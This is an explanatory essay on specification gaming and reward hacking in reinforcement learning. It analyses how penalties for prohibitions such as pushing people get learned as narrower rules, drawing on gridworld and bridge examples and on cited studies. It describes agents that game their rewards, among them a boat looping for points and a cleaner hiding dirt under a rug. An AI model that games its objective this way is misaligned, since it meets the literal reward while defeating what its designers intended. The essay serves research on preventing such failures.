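# Specification gaming in moral constraints: how a reward-encoded prohibition can be learned as a narrower rule than the one intended

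## Rewards, penalties and the three forms a rule takes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, called the reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game players and, more recently, language models. Some of the rules people want an agent to follow are prohibitions, such as not shoving or hurting anyone while it does its job. Designers usually teach a prohibition by subtracting reward whenever the agent commits the forbidden act. The agent may then avoid exactly what is penalised and still bring about, in some other way, what the designer meant to rule out. The rule passes from the designer's intention into the reward, and from the reward into behaviour, and part of it can be lost at either step.

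### How an agent learns from reward

A delivery robot moves on a grid two cells high and five cells wide. It starts in the top left cell and has to bring a parcel to the top right one. A *state* describes everything relevant at one moment, here the robot's position and, later on, the positions of any people. An *action* is one of the moves the robot can make: left, right, up or down. A *policy* is the robot's way of choosing an action in each state, and training changes it. After every action, the robot enters a new state and receives a reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) models a similar delivery task, with a reward of +1 for arriving at the destination and 0 for every other step.

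Training steers the policy towards a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Dargasz suggests a value near 1, such as 0.99, but 0.9 makes the arithmetic easier to see. The straight route along the top row takes four moves and earns its only reward on the fourth, so the return is 0.9³ = 0.729. A detour through the bottom row takes six moves and returns 0.9⁵, about 0.590. Discounting alone therefore makes going straight the best policy, even though the reward function has no term for speed.

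When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return. This setup is called a Markov decision process, and it consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. A consideration that is not represented in any of these does not affect which policy is best.

### Two ways to write a prohibition

If a person is standing in the middle cell of the top row, an agent taking the straight route shoves them aside on its second move. The current reward doesn't penalize this, so the straight route still scores higher, 0.729 to 0.590. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *AI Safety Gridworlds* about a robot that has to move a box. An objective that covers only the box gives the robot no reason to avoid the vase in its way or the people it might bump into. They add that listing every such constraint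 by hand is laborious and brittle.

The simplest remedy is a negative reward. Dargasz, whose main setting is a narrow bridge over a river, subtracts 1 when the agent pushes a person into the water. The same penalty on the strip lowers the return of the straight route to −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, below the detour's 0.590. A much smaller penalty would also work. Let w be the *penalty weight*, the size of the penalty for a violation relative to the task reward. The detour has the higher return once 0.729 − 0.9w falls below 0.590, which happens at a w of about 0.154. Below that weight, the best policy still pushes the person, because the gain from taking the straight route outweighs the penalty.

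The alternative is to keep violations in a separate account. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost function c and a limit d, and the problem becomes:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

This is the form that Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, use for a set of simulated robot tasks. Their cost signals register such things as collisions with obstacles, speeding, a restricted limb touching the ground, or the robot leaving a permitted region. Their case for the separate account is that a designer who folds safety into the reward has to find the right balance between the two by hand, whereas a designer who sets a limit leaves that balancing to the training. (One of the seven safety methods they compare does simply subtract cost from reward.)

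The cost limit needs some care when the rule is moral. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost over an episode stays below 25, which makes sense for brushing against hazards but less sense for pushing people. The limit also applies to an average, so if each push adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 0.1 allows roughly one push every ten episodes, ignoring discounting. Dargasz considers a limit of zero for both pushing people and letting them drown, but points out that this may leave the agent with no permissible action when the two duties conflict.

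Someone still has to define a push in either version. *ROSARL* (2023), which argues for better reward functions over separate costs, objects that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function. Moving the prohibition into a cost lets the designer set how much violation to tolerate, but it doesn't fix a definition of "violation" that leaves cases out.

### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that earned points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching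 fire and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the task description rather than the learning algorithm, which did what it was designed to do. Better algorithms can therefore make the problem worse, since a strong one may find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

Many authors call specification gaming "reward hacking". In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploits that arise during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation. They count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly but developers or users did not intend it. This test readily applies to prohibitions too, provided the intention covers what should not happen while the task is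 being done.

There is also a formal version, which Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates. Call the reward that the designer really cares about the true reward, and the one the agent trains on the proxy. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

J_proxy(π₁) > J_proxy(π₂) while J_true(π₁) < J_true(π₂),

where J stands for expected return. On the strip without a penalty, "go straight" and "go round" are such a pair. The definition is undemanding, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* objects that hackability leaves open whether the policy that training actually produces does any harm, let alone how much.

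*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, and many of them are cases of gaming. It illustrates the mechanism with a household robot whose owner wants everything put where it belongs. The reward measures visible clutter, so the robot hides things under tables. Because the anecdotes were hand-picked, they don't show how common gaming is, but they are some evidence that it isn't limited to an earlier generation of algorithms.

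### Intended, encoded and learned

The rule "do not push people" has three forms by the time a robot acts on it. The *intended rule* is what the designer, or the people the designer answers to, want the agent not to do. The *encoded rule* is what the reward or cost function penalises. The *learned rule* is the pattern that the trained agent's behaviour follows.

These are working labels, not established terms, but they have a close precedent. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal, design and revealed specifications. In its example, a robot should move a mug without breaking anything. The designers might specify this as keeping a certain distance from other objects, with penalties for slowness and for putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot's behaviour may differ from both the aim and the design. The revealed specification is the observed behaviour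 itself, whereas a learned rule is a generalisation about that behaviour, and more than one generalisation may fit the same observations.

The *specification gap* is the difference between the intended and the encoded rule. Suppose an engineer implements the prohibition as a loss of 1 whenever the robot's bumper registers contact with a person, and a crate that the robot can push stands in front of it. The robot goes straight, and the crate shoves the person aside. Because the bumper touches only the crate, the robot has obeyed the encoded rule, and its return is 0.729.

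*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification by Pan and colleagues that divides such gaps into misweighting, ontological errors and scope errors. On the strip, a penalty of 0.1 for pushing would be a misweighting, a penalty for a bumper reading instead of a push would be an ontological error, and a penalty that applied only in the top row would be a scope error.

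The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the encoded and the learned rule, and it shows up in situations unlike those in training. If we remove the crate, repair the penalty so that it covers a push by any means, and train the robot with the person always in the middle of the top row, it will learn the detour. But it could equally have learned to go round people or to use the bottom row. As long as the person stays put, the two policies produce the same moves and the same return, so we can't tell them apart by watching the robot. If the person moves to the bottom row, a robot that learned to use that row walks into them and loses a point. DeepMind researchers study a closely related failure called goal misgeneralisation, and stress that it can occur even when the specification is correct (DeepMind, 2022).

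Only the crate case is specification gaming in the strict sense, because the robot scores well only there. A better penalty would have fixed it, but in the second case the penalty was already right and the robot needed more varied training. The gaps can offset each other. For example, a robot that had learned to keep well clear of people would also keep the crate away from them, although no penalty required it.

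Leike and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They give each test environment a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which represents what the experimenters actually want. They call a failure a specification problem if the two functions differ, and a robustness problem if the functions are identical but the agent still does badly. Robustness problems also include matters such as adversaries and unsafe exploration.

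The experimenters can compare the two functions only because they wrote both. In real applications, Leike and colleagues say, the performance function is implicit in what the designer wants, and neither the agent nor the designer can consult it. This is a large part of why direct evidence on narrowly learned prohibitions comes mostly from small simulated worlds, often grids of a few dozen cells. Small grids also keep learning easy and leave few confounding factors. Leike and colleagues treat their environments, none larger than ten cells by ten, as minimal checks: an algorithm that misbehaves there is unlikely to behave safely somewhere more complicated, while good behaviour there is much weaker evidence of safety elsewhere.

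### Why a prohibition is not just another goal

If the robot fails to deliver the parcel, its return is 0 when it could have been 0.729. The shortfall appears in the training log, and somebody will look for the cause. With a prohibition, a robot that causes harm collects no penalties if the penalty is too narrow to register that harm, so its penalty record looks the same as that of a robot that never harms anyone. In the crate case, the robot also gets the highest return possible on the strip, so nothing in the log would prompt anyone to investigate.

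In principle, prohibitions should be easier to check than obligations. Dargasz borrows a distinction from the formal study of programs between *safety properties* (something bad never happens) and *liveness properties* (something good eventually happens). A finite stretch of behaviour can show that an agent has violated a safety property, but not a liveness property, since the good thing might still happen later. But a monitor needs a description of the bad event, and if it uses the encoded rule, it will miss any violation the penalty doesn't cover.

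The contrast is one of degree, because failure to reach a badly measured goal can also go unnoticed. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a five-by-five room with four dirty cells, a bin, and a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. The cleaning agent can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it. Across 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always used the rug scored 24.0 on the sensor and put no dirt in the bin, while one that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. An agent that learned from the sensor alone on one fixed layout scored 23 and delivered nothing. Osei then penalised covering dirt and ending the episode while still carrying it. An agent trained with these penalties also scored 23, never used the rug, and delivered two of the four units.

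This result doesn't prove that a penalty on named acts is enough, because the second agent also trained for 800 episodes rather than 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, where the program accidentally overwrote those demonstrations, performance fell back towards that of the first agent. More importantly, the two penalties cover every way of fooling the sensor in this room, since Osei proves that the gain in sensor score there always equals the deliveries plus the penalised acts. The proof works because Osei designed the room and could list all the ways to fool the sensor, but nobody has such a list for pushing people.

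*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the field, recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. This is easy for a delivery goal, since someone can count parcels. For a prohibition, the separate metric has to be either a second, broader description of the forbidden thing or a person who watches and would recognise it. Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications that go unnoticed in testing and appear only over long periods or in large-scale use. Such a misspecification could easily go unnoticed in a prohibition with no recorded violations.

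## Why a heavier penalty does not widen the rule

On the two-row strip, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the best policy from shoving the person to going round them. But raising the weight does not fix a penalty that is too narrow, such as a penalty for pushing when the robot crowds people without ever pushing them. It has no effect if the robot can already avoid pushing with certainty, and only a partial effect if pushing depends partly on chance.

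### Ties at zero

On the narrow bridge in Dargasz's simulation, the agent is penalized only for an actual push. Suppose the agent arrives while a person is walking across. It can shove past them, follow them at a safe distance, or wait on the bank until the bridge is clear. As before, delivery earns 1 and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that shoving takes 8 steps before the delivery step, following takes 10, and waiting takes 14. The table gives the return of each policy at three penalty weights, with the penalty undiscounted.

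| Policy | Steps | Pushes | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shove | 8 | 1 | 0.430 | −0.570 | −99.570 |
| Follow | 10 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Wait | 14 | 0 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.229 |

Shoving has the highest return until w reaches about 0.082. Above that, following does. Waiting never comes out on top, however large w becomes.

The same thing happens with any penalty on a specific act. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the expected return of a policy as a sum over states and actions:

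J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Let N(π) be the expected number of penalised acts under policy π, with later acts counting for less, and let w be the weight of the penalty. The return is J_task(π) − w·N(π), where J_task(π) is the return from the task alone. If a policy never performs the penalised act, N(π) = 0 and its return is J_task(π), whatever the value of w. Increasing w therefore does not change how such policies rank against each other, and the best of them is the one with the highest task return.

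A separate cost account doesn't break the tie either, since following and waiting both cost nothing and so satisfy any limit, including zero.

The tie is harmless if the task happens to reward what the designer wanted anyway. For example, if there is a second, empty bridge nearby, the quickest route might avoid the person altogether. The argument also applies only to the best policies. An agent that is still exploring will sometimes bump into people by accident, and a heavy penalty could make it avoid occupied bridges for a while. But a designer could rely on this effect only if the agent did not learn its task properly.

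### When a push is a matter of chance

So far following has been perfectly safe. Suppose instead that the person may stop or turn back, so that following causes a push with probability p. (Dargasz's simulator has a setting for the chance that a collision knocks someone into the water, but that makes no difference to an agent that follows without colliding.) If we again ignore discounting of the penalty, and assume that a push doesn't delay the delivery, following now returns 0.349 − pw on average. Waiting still returns 0.229. The agent follows as long as

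p · w < 0.12

At a weight of 1, it accepts any risk of a push below 12 percent. That limit falls to 1.2 percent at a weight of 10 and to 0.12 percent at a weight of 100.

A heavier penalty therefore makes this agent more careful. If the designer objects to occupied bridges only because somebody might end up in the river, the weight is the right thing to adjust. But the agent stays off a bridge only when a push is likely enough, not whenever people are on it. If a handrail makes pushing impossible, the agent will follow people onto the bridge at any penalty weight, even if the designer also wanted to spare them from being followed closely by a robot.

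A very large weight can widen the rule, but the agent then gives up the delivery. Suppose that waiting also carries a small risk, say one in a thousand, because someone may step onto the bridge after the agent has started across. Once w exceeds about 229, the expected penalty for waiting is larger than the 0.229 it earns, and the best policy is to stay at home.

A weighted penalty also adds up violations across episodes, so ten pushes in one episode reduce the total reward by as much as one push in each of ten episodes. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) studied the effect of this in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. Their three rules prohibited killing harmless animals, harvesting more than eight units of wood in an episode, and killing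 hostile creatures from more than five tiles away. Some agents trained with a weighted penalty, at one of five weights between 0.1 and 10. Others trained on an objective that removes nearly all credit for an episode's game score once the violations in that episode exceed a stated limit.

The methods are indistinguishable when comparing average return against average violations, but they differ in their worst episodes. With a budget of one violation and about the same average return, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.04 violations under the per-episode objective and 2.20 under the weighted penalty. The figure was 1.14 for a third method, which adjusts the weight during training until the average number of violations meets a limit. A fixed penalty per violation can't express the rule "never more than once", so some of what designers try to achieve with a penalty weight may require a different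 kind of objective.

But the per-episode objective doesn't widen the rule either. Singh and colleagues evaluate every agent with the same detector that defines violations in training. An agent that approaches a hostile creature and kills it from exactly five tiles away commits no violation in training or evaluation.

### Rewards that rank policies in opposite orders

Suppose the people the designer answers to do mind the robot entering an occupied bridge, and would subtract 0.5 for it. Under this intended reward, following is worth 0.349 − 0.5 = −0.151 and waiting is worth 0.229. Under the encoded reward, following is worth 0.349 and waiting is still worth 0.229. An agent that switches from waiting to following therefore does better by the encoded reward and worse by the intended one.

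Such a reversal is enough to make two reward functions hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define the term. Neither policy pushes anyone, so the penalty for pushing does not enter the comparison, and no choice of w can remove the reversal.

Leaving something out of a reward doesn't always have this effect. If the intended penalty for entering had been 0.1, following would have scored higher under both rewards, because the agent gains 0.12 by not waiting. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for cleaning just the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters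 less in total than any one thing included. A designer who penalises pushing but omits crowding is betting that this condition holds, usually without knowing the numbers.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" shows that a proxy reward is almost always hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The result covers all policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions, including policies that choose actions at random. On this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value.

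This is because the expected return J(π) is linear in the visit counts F. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. Small changes to a random policy's action probabilities can move it slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two reward functions point the same way, some small change increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. The theorem also applies if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

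This standard may be too strict to be of much use to a designer. Suppose the designer notices the crowding and adds a penalty of 0.3 for entering an occupied bridge, when the intended penalty is 0.5. Waiting is now the best policy under both rewards, as the designer wanted. But following has an encoded return of 0.049 and an intended return of −0.151, while never leaving home is worth 0, so the two rewards rank these policies differently and the pair of rewards is still hackable. This disagreement would matter if training stopped after the agent had learned to follow but before it had learned to wait, but otherwise there seems to be little reason to worry about it.

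Skalse and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their definition as arguably too strict, and they cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackability condition clearly too restrictive, because a proxy meets it only if it matches the true reward up to scaling.

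Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring small reversals by counting a pair of policies only if their true values differ by more than some threshold ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts this to a related failure, in which the agent has the right reward but a faulty model of its environment. There the difference must exceed ε in both the real environment and the agent's model. The bridge example counts under either test for a reasonable ε. Following and waiting differ by 0.38 under the intended reward and by 0.12 under the encoded one, which are large differences when a delivery is worth at most 1.

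### What changes when the agent has fewer options

The theorem fails if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never randomise. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function on such a list, another exists that ranks the policies differently, is not constant, and is still unhackable. The second function turns a strict preference into a tie without reversing any.

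*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original statement lacks: the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies they always do, and the result fails because two reward functions that each favour one of the policies must favour either the same one or different ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses such a two-policy list, containing the trained policy and a reference policy, so testing for hackability requires only one comparison.

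The existence result guarantees that some unhackable alternative exists, but the penalty the designer has written may not be one. In the bridge example, it would help to remove the agent's option of following people onto the bridge. The agent would then have to choose between shoving and waiting, and waiting scores higher under both rewards once the penalty for a push exceeds about 0.2.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that unless designers give up on optimising rewards, they have to prevent hacking by limiting either the available policies or how hard the agent optimises. A heavy penalty in effect limits the policies by ruling out every one that pushes people, but it leaves both following and waiting, which the encoded reward ranked in the wrong order.

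### Computing a weight that is high enough

A designer who is satisfied with the definition of the forbidden act still has to decide how heavily to penalise it. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) give a method for calculating this in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They separate the ordinary task reward from an ethical reward, which subtracts 1 for each violation of a norm and adds something for praiseworthy acts that no norm requires. The agent trains on the task reward plus w times the ethical reward, and the aim is to find the smallest w that makes ethical behaviour optimal.

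Their example is a game in which an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking the path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take a detour to a bin. The agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching the destination and −1 for every other step. A separate ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin.

The method begins by computing the policies that are best for at least one positive weight, a set known as the convex hull. In this game there are three:

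| Policy | Task value | Norm penalty | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The next step is to identify the policy with the highest ethical value and the runner-up. The weight w must be large enough that the ethical policy's lead in ethical value outweighs its loss on the task. Here it loses 1.43 − 0.59 = 0.84 and leads by 0.12, so w must exceed 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. In general, the inequality must hold from every state the agent might be in. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues then trained an agent at a weight of 7.1, and it learned to take the garbage to the bin.

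They prove that a sufficient weight exists for any finite environment, provided that at least one policy breaks no norms and also earns as much praise as possible. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) presents this as a change of approach: the designer shapes the environment so that ethical behaviour earns the most reward, and any learning algorithm that finds the optimal policy will then find an ethical one. Where the condition holds and training succeeds, this also prevents the bad episodes that Singh and colleagues found under weighted penalties, because if the average number of violations is zero, no episode can contain any.

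The guarantee depends on what "ethical" means in the proof. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy *ethical-optimal* if it has the highest task value among all the policies that fully satisfy the ethical reward. This definition includes the same tie-break as the bridge example. If the only norm is against pushing, following and waiting both satisfy it fully, but following delivers sooner, so the ethical-optimal policy is to follow. The method would correctly return a weight just above 0.082, the point at which following overtakes shoving, and the robot would still walk onto the occupied bridge.

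In the garbage game, the Regimented and Ethical policies also tie, since both have a norm penalty of zero, and only the separate reward for using the bin distinguishes them. Without that reward, the Regimented policy would score 0.84 higher than the Ethical one at every weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues got the behaviour they wanted because they had rewarded using the bin, and the weight then made the agent act on that reward.

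### The method on the bridge

Dargasz applied the method to her own simulation, with the penalty for pushing as the norm and a reward for rescuing people from the river as the praiseworthy act. A weight of 0.53 was enough if the agent always started from the same position, but covering every state required 3.56. The higher weight was needed for a state in which the agent is one step from completing its delivery but needs to turn back to rescue somebody. It therefore reflects the agent's incentive to finish the delivery before a rescue, and has little to do with pushing.

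Dargasz trained an agent at a weight of 3.45 and tested it for 1,000 episodes. It delivered the parcel every time and pushed nobody. Someone ended up in the water in 874 episodes, and the agent rescued people in all of them. Dargasz says the agent avoided pushing because a push loses a full point in the ethical account, whereas waiting one step only slightly delays the delivery or a rescue. The agent had also learned where the person on the far bank would fall in, and went there beforehand to wait.

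These are good results for the encoded rule, but they are a less clean test of the formal guarantee, because 3.45 is slightly below the 3.56 she had calculated for the full set of states. She also had to estimate that set by random sampling, as it was too large to list by hand. She warns that the method doesn't carry over directly to environments with chance events, since it assumes that each action leads to a single next state. The theorem has no such restriction, and the garbage game includes some randomness, so this may be a limit of the available software more than of the theory.

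We can't tell from this whether the agent kept off occupied bridges. Dargasz's own version of the intended rule forbids stepping onto a bridge while someone is on it, and she built that version into a program that judges another of her agents. Her test totals count pushes, not steps onto occupied bridges, so an agent that followed people across in every episode, always one step behind, would also have scored zero.

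In another of her environments, the weight made the agent act on a flaw in how the problem was encoded. A person is in the water but in no danger of drowning, and the agent can reach them by a short path or by a slightly longer one that passes the delivery point. Dargasz computed a weight of 2.39 and trained an agent with it. When she placed this agent right next to its delivery point, it walked around it. She says this was likely because an episode ended as soon as the agent delivered the parcel, so by delivering first it would have lost the reward for the rescue. In a real job, where the robot goes on working after each delivery, avoiding the delivery point would make no sense. She proposes changing the training setup so that delivering first no longer rules out a rescue. A higher weight would only have given the agent more reason to avoid the delivery point.

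## Penalising the act, the situation, the outcome or its cause

Adjusting the weight of a penalty can't correct for penalising the wrong thing, so the designer has to decide what "do not push people" forbids. It could forbid the shove itself, putting someone at risk of a fall, a person ending up in the river for any reason, or a person ending up there only if the robot caused it. People rarely have to choose between these readings, because a typical push breaks the rule under all of them. The table shows less typical cases, where the readings give different results.

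| What happens | Shoving someone | Putting someone at risk | Someone in the river | Causing that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot shoves a person, who falls in | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The robot shoves a person, who keeps their footing | yes | yes | no | no |
| The robot follows a person closely and nothing happens | no | yes | no | no |
| The robot follows a person closely, and they take fright and fall in | no | yes | yes | yes |
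| A person slips off the bank with no robot nearby | no | no | yes | no |

The penalty in Dargasz's simulation is narrower than any of the four columns. Her agent loses reward only if it steps onto a bridge tile where a person is standing and that person is in the water after the move, which happens only in the first row. In two of her layouts, a collision knocks the person into the water only half the time, so the average penalty per collision is halved, as if she had halved the penalty's weight.

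She describes the duty more broadly. She wants the agent to avoid collisions because of the risk of pushing someone into the water.

### Rules that cover too little or too much

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described this kind of mismatch in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule picks out cases by some recognisable feature and serves a purpose. A restaurant that bans dogs, for example, wants to prevent disturbance. The ban is *over-inclusive* because it keeps out a sleeping guide dog, and *under-inclusive* because it lets in a shouting customer. Schauer doesn't regard this as a drafting error, because if a rule never applied where its purpose was absent, people would be applying the purpose itself and the rule would make no difference.

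An agent trained on a penalty has only the penalised feature to learn from, whereas a waiter enforcing a ban on dogs can see what the ban is for and let a guide dog in.

Whether a penalty covers too much or too little also depends on what the designer wants it to prevent. Suppose the robot loses reward for following someone closely across a bridge. If the designer only wants to keep people out of the river, the penalty is over-inclusive, since most people who are followed don't fall in. If the designer also wants to spare people the experience of being followed closely by a robot, the penalty covers exactly the right cases.

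### Doing harm, allowing it and risking it

One reason to prefer a penalty on the robot's own conduct is the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, reject this view, and nearly all of their opponents accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* warns against confusing this dispute with other questions, such as whether the agent intended the harm, or made it certain rather than likely. A poisoner has killed her victim even if the poison had a 20 percent chance of failing, while the only person able to water a plant can guarantee its death by doing nothing. A penalty on the robot's own conduct may therefore not reflect the risks the robot creates.

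Warren Quinn defends the distinction from the victim's point of view. He argues that if others may injure me whenever they gain more than I lose, my body isn't really mine. The encyclopedia cites Frances Kamm's point that victim-based reasons like this arguably apply to machines as much as to people, whereas reasons based on the agent's own point of view might not apply to a machine without experiences.

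Dargasz shows how a designer could write the distinction into the cost limits of a constrained problem. Setting the limit to zero for pushes and to one for drownings prioritises avoiding direct harm over preventing harm that would occur anyway. She also notes that if the agent were absent, it could not push anyone, but people might still drown. The agent can therefore avoid pushing people through restraint alone, but to prevent drownings it has to leave its delivery and go to help.

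### A case for the narrow rule

The narrow penalty may have been good enough. Dargasz tested an agent that combines a delivery policy with a filter trained on the push penalty. The filter blocks moves likely to push someone. The agent had also learned that rescuing a drowning person takes priority over not pushing people. In 1,000 episodes it delivered every parcel, rescued everyone who needed it and pushed people 44 times. It also detected 44 conflicts between the two duties, so she concludes that it pushed people only when a rescue required it.

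The agent still stepped onto occupied bridges, which the program acting as its moral judge counts as a violation. But Dargasz calls the agent's version of the rule "a reasonable interpretation": it may come close to people as long as it doesn't push them. If the purpose is to keep people out of the water, it seems a stricter rule would only have slowed deliveries in these tests.

The 44 pushes are open to dispute, even though the agent pulled everyone out afterwards. Kamm imagines driving five people to hospital for urgent treatment when a healthy person is blocking the road. It seems wrong to drive over that person, even to save the five. The agent faced a milder version of this choice.

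The more serious objection is that the simulated people walk along fixed paths and never stop or turn back unexpectedly. Following one tile behind someone therefore carries no risk, and a rule against risking a push forbids the same moves as a rule against pushing. Dargasz's less predictable layouts vary the chance that a collision knocks someone in and the chance that a person in the water drowns, but not the way people walk. If one real pedestrian in 200 stopped abruptly and was knocked in by the robot behind them, following this closely would put about five people in the river per thousand crossings. The result supports the narrow rule only for people who walk as predictably as those in the simulation.

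### Penalising the act

An older method for text adventure games shows how short-sighted a penalty on acts can be. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues released a set of these games with human labels for morally significant actions. To steer an agent away from immoral choices, they had a language model rate each available action and subtracted a fixed amount from the value of any action it rated as immoral:

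Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − k · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here Q(c, a) is the agent's estimate of the return from action a in context c, f(a) is the immorality rating and τ is the threshold. The bracket equals 1 if the rating exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty, k, is 10.

Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics in Action*, object that this penalty "depends solely on the immediate action". It does not account for whether a harmless action leads to a point where nearly every remaining option is harmful. It can also block a minor wrong that would have led to fewer wrongs overall.

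The same thing can happen on a bridge one tile wide. The robot steps on behind one person, and then another person steps on behind the robot. If both people stand still, the robot can't move forwards or backwards without pushing one of them, although stepping onto the bridge wasn't a push. Dargasz's filter would not have predicted this situation, because she trained it on single-move episodes to predict whether the next move would push someone. Her test layouts never put the agent between two people.

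A penalty in the reward itself is less short-sighted, because the return includes later penalties. If stepping onto the bridge often leads to a push, the agent learns that stepping onto the bridge has a lower return. Li and colleagues achieve something similar by training a second network to predict the immorality that follows from an action. They adjust the weight on this prediction during training to keep immorality below a limit.

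However, that network only adds up labels on individual acts. In one of their examples, from the game *Zork*, the agent is up a tree and drops a bird's nest containing a jewelled egg, which the human label marks as mildly harmful to others. Li and colleagues reduce the labels to a yes or a no for training, so dropping the nest is penalised as heavily as a far worse act. If nobody had labelled it, looking further ahead wouldn't help, because the agent would foresee no penalty. On the bridge, a robot that plans many moves ahead will still follow people closely if only pushes are penalised.

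### Penalising the situation

A designer who wants the robot to stay off occupied bridges could instead penalise the situation, so that the robot loses w in every state in which it and a person are both on the bridge. This penalty can fail to cover the push itself, even though it looks stricter than a penalty for pushing.

Suppose a person is standing on the first tile of the bridge and the robot is on the bank next to them. The robot steps onto that tile, and the person falls into the water. In the new state, the robot is on the bridge and the person isn't, so the robot loses nothing. If it had followed the person across at a safe distance, it would have lost w at every step when both were on the bridge.

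With the figures used earlier, shoving returns 0.430 before any penalty, following returns 0.349 and waiting returns 0.229. If the push happens on the first tile, shoving and waiting both avoid the new penalty, so shoving has the highest return at every weight. Raising w only lowers the return from following. If the person is further along, the robot incurs one penalty for stepping onto the bridge and can then avoid further penalties by pushing them off.

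The problem is that the penalty depends on the state after the move, when the person is no longer on the bridge. Keeping a separate penalty for pushing would solve this, since any weight above about 0.2 makes waiting better than shoving. Alternatively, the designer could base the penalty on the state before each move, so that the robot loses w whenever it moves onto or along the bridge while someone is on it. This includes stepping onto the person's tile, so waiting is the best policy once w exceeds about 0.2.

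This version is close to the rule that Dargasz's judge applies, but it can penalise shoving someone less than following them across, even though shoving is worse. Suppose that following them involves three penalised moves. Shoving them involves only one, because the bridge is empty afterwards. The rule therefore works only as long as the robot gets more reward for waiting, or staying at home, than for crossing an occupied bridge in either way.

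Waiting doesn't help if the bridge never empties. If one person stands still on a bridge one tile wide, the rule correctly closes it, because the robot could cross only by pushing them. When Dargasz placed a motionless person on one of two bridges, an agent trained with its filter switched on learned to take the other bridge and delivered in all 1,000 test episodes. A bridge can also stay occupied because people keep arriving. The robot could then cross among them without touching anyone, but with a high enough penalty it will keep waiting on the bank.

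The rule can also strand a robot that is already on the bridge. Suppose the robot is halfway across when somebody steps on from the far side. Every move along the bridge now incurs the penalty w, including backing away to let the person through. Standing still incurs no penalty, so the robot stays put and blocks the way. Under Dargasz's judge, an agent already on the bridge is also supposed to stop.

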